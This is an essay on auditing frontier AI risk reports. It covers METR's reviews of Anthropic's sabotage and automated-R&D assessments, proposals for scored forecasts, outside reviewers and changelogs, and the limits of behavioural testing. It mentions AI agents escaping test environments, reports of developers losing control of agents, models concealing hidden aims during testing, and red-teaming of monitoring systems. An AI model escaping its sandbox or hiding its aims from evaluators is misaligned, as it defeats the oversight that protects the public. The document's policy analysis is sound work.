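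Anthropic has repeatedly let METR review its risk reports. In March, METR (2026) published a review of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model. Anthropic gave the reviewers an unredacted copy, and they found that the report generally presented the evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) was much more critical of Anthropic's February report on automated research. The concern is that AI could speed up the development of more capable AI, leaving less time to make it safe. The reviewers did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR thought the survey's sample, questions and framing made its results weak evidence about the overall risk.

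In the public version of its new report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. Using numbers from the private report, METR calculated that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

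The public sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than two, but a reader would probably have taken it to mean that Anthropic was well below two. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

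For its wider study of Anthropic, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the speed-up.

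The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a serious reason, because publishing the evidence might add to the danger METR was assessing. Redaction also protects Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are.

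METR had less freedom in a review of another part of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions at its request. But they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could judge its reasoning better than its facts. For the larger November study, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR accepted no payment for that study apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

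On 10 November, five days after METR published its criticism, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observed effects of current ones. METR's review may have influenced the company, even though METR had no power to delay anything. But a company preparing to sell shares also has legal reasons not to understate a risk.

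Anthropic's faults in this area are better documented than any other developer's, partly because it let reviewers compare its public and private reports. A company that refuses outsiders this access might have a much wider gap between the two without anyone being able to reveal it.

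## Which design features would work for frontier AI

METR could compare Anthropic's public and private estimates only because Anthropic chose to share both. The record of older duties to anticipate risk supports six features that would make such checks depend less on a developer's goodwill, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

| Feature | Evidence from older duties | In AI law now? | What is different about AI |
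|---|---|---|---|
| Objective trigger | Moderate. Organisations often read vague triggers in their own favour, but nobody has compared the same duty with a vague and a numerical trigger | Yes, mostly computing power and revenue | Computation is countable but a rough guide to danger |
| Auditable predictions | Good evidence that vague forecasts can't be checked; little that precise ones improve decisions | Rarely; the EU code asks when future models will reach higher risk levels | Developers can log many incidents, but catastrophes are too rare to score |
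| Reviewer who can reject | Fairly strong for better documents, weak for better decisions | No approval before release | Most of the expertise and evidence is inside the developer |
| Outside enforcement | Strong for getting documents written, weak for accuracy | Yes, by public authorities | Outsiders can rarely see a breach |
| Timing before the decision | Moderate. Early assessments can change designs, but few studies isolate the effect of timing | Partly; the public report is due only at release | Harm can begin during testing |
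| Follow-up | Promising but thin, because so few duties include it | Incident reports and framework reviews, but almost no scoring of forecasts | New models every few months give quick results |

### Assessing a model before it can do harm

Current laws are better at settling which companies must comply than when an assessment is due. Unlike a dam, which can't flood a valley until it is built, a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. A legislature could tie the assessment to events that leave a record, such as the start of a large training run or the first day on which more than 50 employees can use a model. Some companies would limit access to 50 employees to avoid the assessment, but a regulator could at least check the access logs.

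In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, the law professor Andrew Selbst drew another reason for early assessment from NEPA. Engineers make many small choices when building a complex system. If it later fails, investigators may not be able to tell which choice was responsible unless someone recorded the choices and the reasons for them at the time. Canada requires its government agencies to answer about 60 questions about an automated decision system before they build it and again before it goes live, though Selbst noted doubts about how often they do so.

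Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose what developers should report about models they use themselves. SB 53 and the EU code both require some information about internal deployment but leave most of the content to the developer. Charnock and colleagues would start with four items:

- which worrying behaviours the developer watches for, and how it would respond
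- how the internal model's abilities differ from those of public models
- what safeguards apply
- what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews, and how

The last item is especially useful because it includes a number a regulator can track over time. Developers would report after any significant change, and at least every 90 days. The public would get a summary, and regulators or trusted outside reviewers would get the details.

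Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders would struggle to verify these reports, but think developers have little incentive to mislead because a written record could be used against them later. That seems optimistic, given that a true statement in Anthropic's August report left a misleading impression. Direct testing can find problems that a report would miss. For example, METR's David Rein spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

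### Turning "low risk" into a forecast

Suppose a developer writes of the danger that its agents will escape from testing, "We consider this risk to be low." One reader may take "low" to mean one in ten and another one in a million, and no later event could prove the sentence wrong. An auditable version would name an event, a period, a probability and a source of data:

> We estimate a 10% probability that, between 1 January and 30 June 2027, at least one of our agents will gain unauthorised access to a computer outside its test environment. We will count cases from our security logs, which an outside auditor will check.

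In July the auditor can mark this forecast with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. The 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if an agent escapes and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if none does.

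A single score is weak evidence of how well the developer forecasts, because events with a 10% probability sometimes happen. If the developer makes 20 such forecasts, all at 10%, and two of the events happen, its average score is 0.09, much better than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. If ten happen, its average is 0.41, which is worse than if it had always answered 50%.

The rule also rewards honesty. If the true probability is p and the developer forecasts f, its expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p), where lower is better. The developer can affect only the first term, which is zero when f equals p. But the penalty for understating a risk is small. A developer that believes the risk is 10% and publishes 1% raises its expected score only from 0.09 to about 0.098. A company with a commercial reason to sound reassuring might accept that penalty, and a regulator would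 need many forecasts to detect such a small difference.

Scoring forecasts works badly for catastrophes themselves. Suppose one developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% a year, another puts it at 1%, and the second is right. There is about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without a catastrophe. If that happens, both developers will have nearly perfect scores, and the one that was wrong by a factor of ten will have the slightly better score. If a catastrophe does happen, the score will come too late to help prevent it.

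Developers should therefore also forecast intermediate events, which are more common than catastrophes and could lead to one. Examples are an agent escaping from its test environment, outside testers defeating a safeguard within a month of release, or an intruder reaching the servers that hold a model's weights. If the California Attorney General is right that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times, some of these events happen often enough for forecasts of them to be scored.

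A good record on escapes would not prove that a developer judges biological risks well. A developer could reduce the number of recorded escapes by looking for them less carefully, so the auditor would have to test the monitoring as well as read the logs. The developer might also choose events that are easy to predict. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* warned that assessments may settle on measures that suit an organisation but are too far removed from the harm people experience. A regulator could reduce that risk by choosing some of the events itself and putting the same questions to every developer.

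Developers should also state which safeguards their forecasts assume. Otherwise, a developer that predicts many escapes and then fixes the problem would score badly for acting on its own warning.

Selbst preferred open-ended questions because fixed ones can only cover dangers that somebody has already thought of. He cites a satirical paper that applied fairness audits to an imaginary algorithm for choosing which old people to turn into food. The audits checked whether the algorithm chose fairly, but not whether anyone should be making the choice. Developers could answer a common set of scored questions and also explain in their own words what else worries them. The written part matters because Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks had almost no process for finding unlisted dangers.

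Rapid releases make forecasting duties easier to enforce in one respect, because an AI developer could build up dozens of scored forecasts in a year or two. US agencies, by contrast, have up to ten years to review a rule under section 610. A regulator could protect trade secrets by keeping sensitive forecasts sealed and publishing only the number of forecasts a developer had made and its average score.

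### What tests can't establish

Some safety claims are harder to turn into forecasts. Developers mostly test a model by giving it tasks and observing what it does. These tests can show that a model is able to write a computer virus, but not that it has no hidden aims, because a model that conceals an aim throughout testing produces the same results as one that never had it.

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that AI laws rely on behavioural tests for claims the tests can't support. They examined 21 laws, policies and voluntary frameworks. For each, they compared the model access a checker would need with the access outside evaluators routinely get. They gave SB 53 the worst of their three ratings. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act got the middle one, meaning that secure access arrangements could in principle close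 the gap.

Seth and Sankarapu's rating of SB 53 is debatable. The law doesn't require proof that a model has no hidden aims. They accept that a company can comply with a law even if nobody can verify the company's safety claims. They also say California dropped civil penalties when SB 53 replaced the vetoed SB 1047, but SB 53 includes them. Their main argument about testing doesn't depend on how they read SB 53, though.

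They propose adding evidence from inside the model. One example is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But the researchers needed access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators usually lack. A model might also deceive in ways the probe had not learned to recognise.

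Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot in which an outside verifier would repeat three kinds of internal test in a secure computing environment and publish the result, whether or not the tests succeeded. They concede that current secure environments can't run the full set on the largest models. They think governments should ask developers to support narrower claims if the pilot fails. Developers can already make narrower claims in their transparency reports, by saying that testers found no sabotage in a stated set of tests instead of saying that the model doesn't sabotage its developer's work.

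### Who should check, and what they could stop

Of the design features that AI law lacks, the best supported is a reviewer who can withhold something. The nearest substitute is an outside check on whether a developer keeps its promises. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from a review of whether the promises are good enough. A developer that promises very little could pass a compliance check every year. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that Illinois's audits, due from 2028, have the same limit because they test each company against its own standards.

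Homewood and colleagues compared six kinds of possible reviewer, including accounting firms, law firms and organisations that test AI models. They rated none high on both knowledge of AI and experience of compliance reviews. The large accounting firms know how to review compliance but know little about frontier AI, while groups such as METR understand frontier AI but know little about reviewing compliance. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest joint teams.

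They also set out lighter and stricter versions of the review. In the lightest, an accounting firm looks at material such as public documents and organisation charts, and the developer delays nothing whatever the result. This version would make it easy to comply only on paper. In the strictest, reviewers also examine technical systems, and the developer postpones certain actions until it complies in key areas. The developer would still impose the delay on itself, but its board would have to overrule a specific finding to go ahead.

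Giving reviewers access creates security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an Amazon Web Services insider noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. Developers can limit these risks by providing supervised reading rooms and logging which files each reviewer opens.

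States have begun to regulate AI auditors. Illinois requires auditors to have demonstrated expertise in frontier-model safety and developers to publish a summary and a redacted version of each audit report, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. In September 2026 California passed two laws on AI auditing. One sets criteria for official verification organisations and the other requires a register of auditors by 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A software trade association objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. SB 53 still doesn't require developers to hire an auditor. A draft federal bill would make large developers hire verification organisations licensed by the government, according to DLA Piper (2026).

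Enforcement also depends on someone noticing a breach. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions to find breaches. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) concludes from environmental law that who can challenge an assessment matters more than which questions are on the form. Under NEPA, the right to sue helped local groups organise and make demands even when they lost in court.

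Allowing all the lawsuits that NEPA allows would probably lead to padded reports, as it has under NEPA. A right to sue only when a report is missing would use the threat of litigation where it has worked best. A judge can tell whether a report exists without deciding whether a model is dangerous.

### A list of every change

A reviewer who checks a developer against only the latest version of its framework won't notice if the developer has dropped promises it made in earlier versions. Zhu therefore proposes that developers list each material change to a commitment and say whether the change strengthens or weakens it. California requires a justification and the EU code requires a changelog, but neither has to be that detailed.

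Zhu's data offer some support for the proposal. Companies that listed more separate items tended to leave fewer changes unidentified (a correlation of −0.58), while the length of the explanation was more weakly related (−0.24). Both figures are imprecise because they come from only eight revisions. The stronger reason for the duty is that it would take little work, since software can produce a redline in seconds and an employee would only have to label the important changes. The EU's AI Office already receives every update, so it could check signatories' lists itself.

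Companies might comply in form only, by burying one serious change among hundreds of trivial edits. Labelling the direction of each change would make that harder. Even the redline that Zhu traced in full omitted the direction of two of its five material changes. A complete list of changes would give companies another reason not to make firm promises, unless the law set a minimum.

### Objections from the older record

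Most of these proposals let developers keep working while they file forecasts, list changes and undergo yearly audits. A review that developers had to wait for could cause long delays, and critics can point to NEPA as a warning. The median environmental impact statement took 3.6 years, and several generations of AI models can appear in that time. Even a review with OIRA's 90-day limit could take up much of the gap between two releases.

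A veto is the only feature that delays releases, and the living wills required of banks suggest a way to limit the delay. Regulators let banks keep operating while they corrected their plans, and restricted only the one bank whose plan failed again. An AI regulator could let developers with clean audits release models without waiting, and block the next release of any developer that left a serious fault uncorrected. This would avoid a queue for approval, but a dangerous model might still be released between audits.

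The worry about liability is harder to answer. Homewood and colleagues note that a review showing that a company knew of a danger and did nothing could help prove negligence, so employees may tell reviewers less. Charnock and colleagues cite METR's concern that compulsory publication could discourage developers from examining their own practices closely. Selbst also expected publication to make assessments vaguer, and saw advantages in the European approach to data protection, where companies work with a regulator and don't have to publish their assessments. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to notice when a regulator has become too close to a company.

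Legal protection for honest forecasts could help if it rewarded precision. The 1995 US law that protects companies' forecasts requires "meaningful" warnings, yet judges have been more lenient toward vague warnings. A law for AI could protect a developer from being sued merely because a forecast proved wrong, but only if the forecast specified an event, a time period and a probability. A statement such as "We consider this risk to be low" would get no protection, and neither would a developer that hid evidence or ignored its own forecast.

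Developers may also capture their reviewers. Selbst expected professional assessors to depend on the companies they assess and to compete for work by being friendly to them. Illinois bans tying an auditor's pay to the audit's result, but the developer still hires the auditor and can replace it the next year. Homewood and colleagues reply that auditors also need a reputation for honesty, although this offers less protection when there are only a few large clients. A regulator could remove the incentive to please a client by assigning auditors and charging developers for them.

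That would not solve the shortage of experts. Three people who wrote or advised on the Carnegie report by Ziosi and co-authors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives developers' reports. Such moves can create conflicts of interest, but they also spread knowledge, and a regulator that banned them might struggle to hire anyone qualified.

Some critics fear that assessment duties take the place of limits on what developers may do. SB 1047 would have required outside safety checks and a way to shut a model down, and SB 53 requires neither. Americans for Responsible Innovation quote Governor Newsom as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough". The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi and co-authors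 also see SB 53 as a first step that will produce evidence for later policy. Selbst's work supports this view, because a government can learn from assessments even if only some companies do them well.

Environmental law suggests that assessments and limits can coexist. Congress passed the Endangered Species Act in 1973, almost four years after NEPA took effect. A NEPA forecast that a dam will wipe out a protected salmon run matters more because the Endangered Species Act may forbid that result. US law has few comparable limits on AI models. If a developer forecast a 30% chance that its agents would break into another company's computers within six months, SB 53 would block the model's release only if the developer's own framework did.
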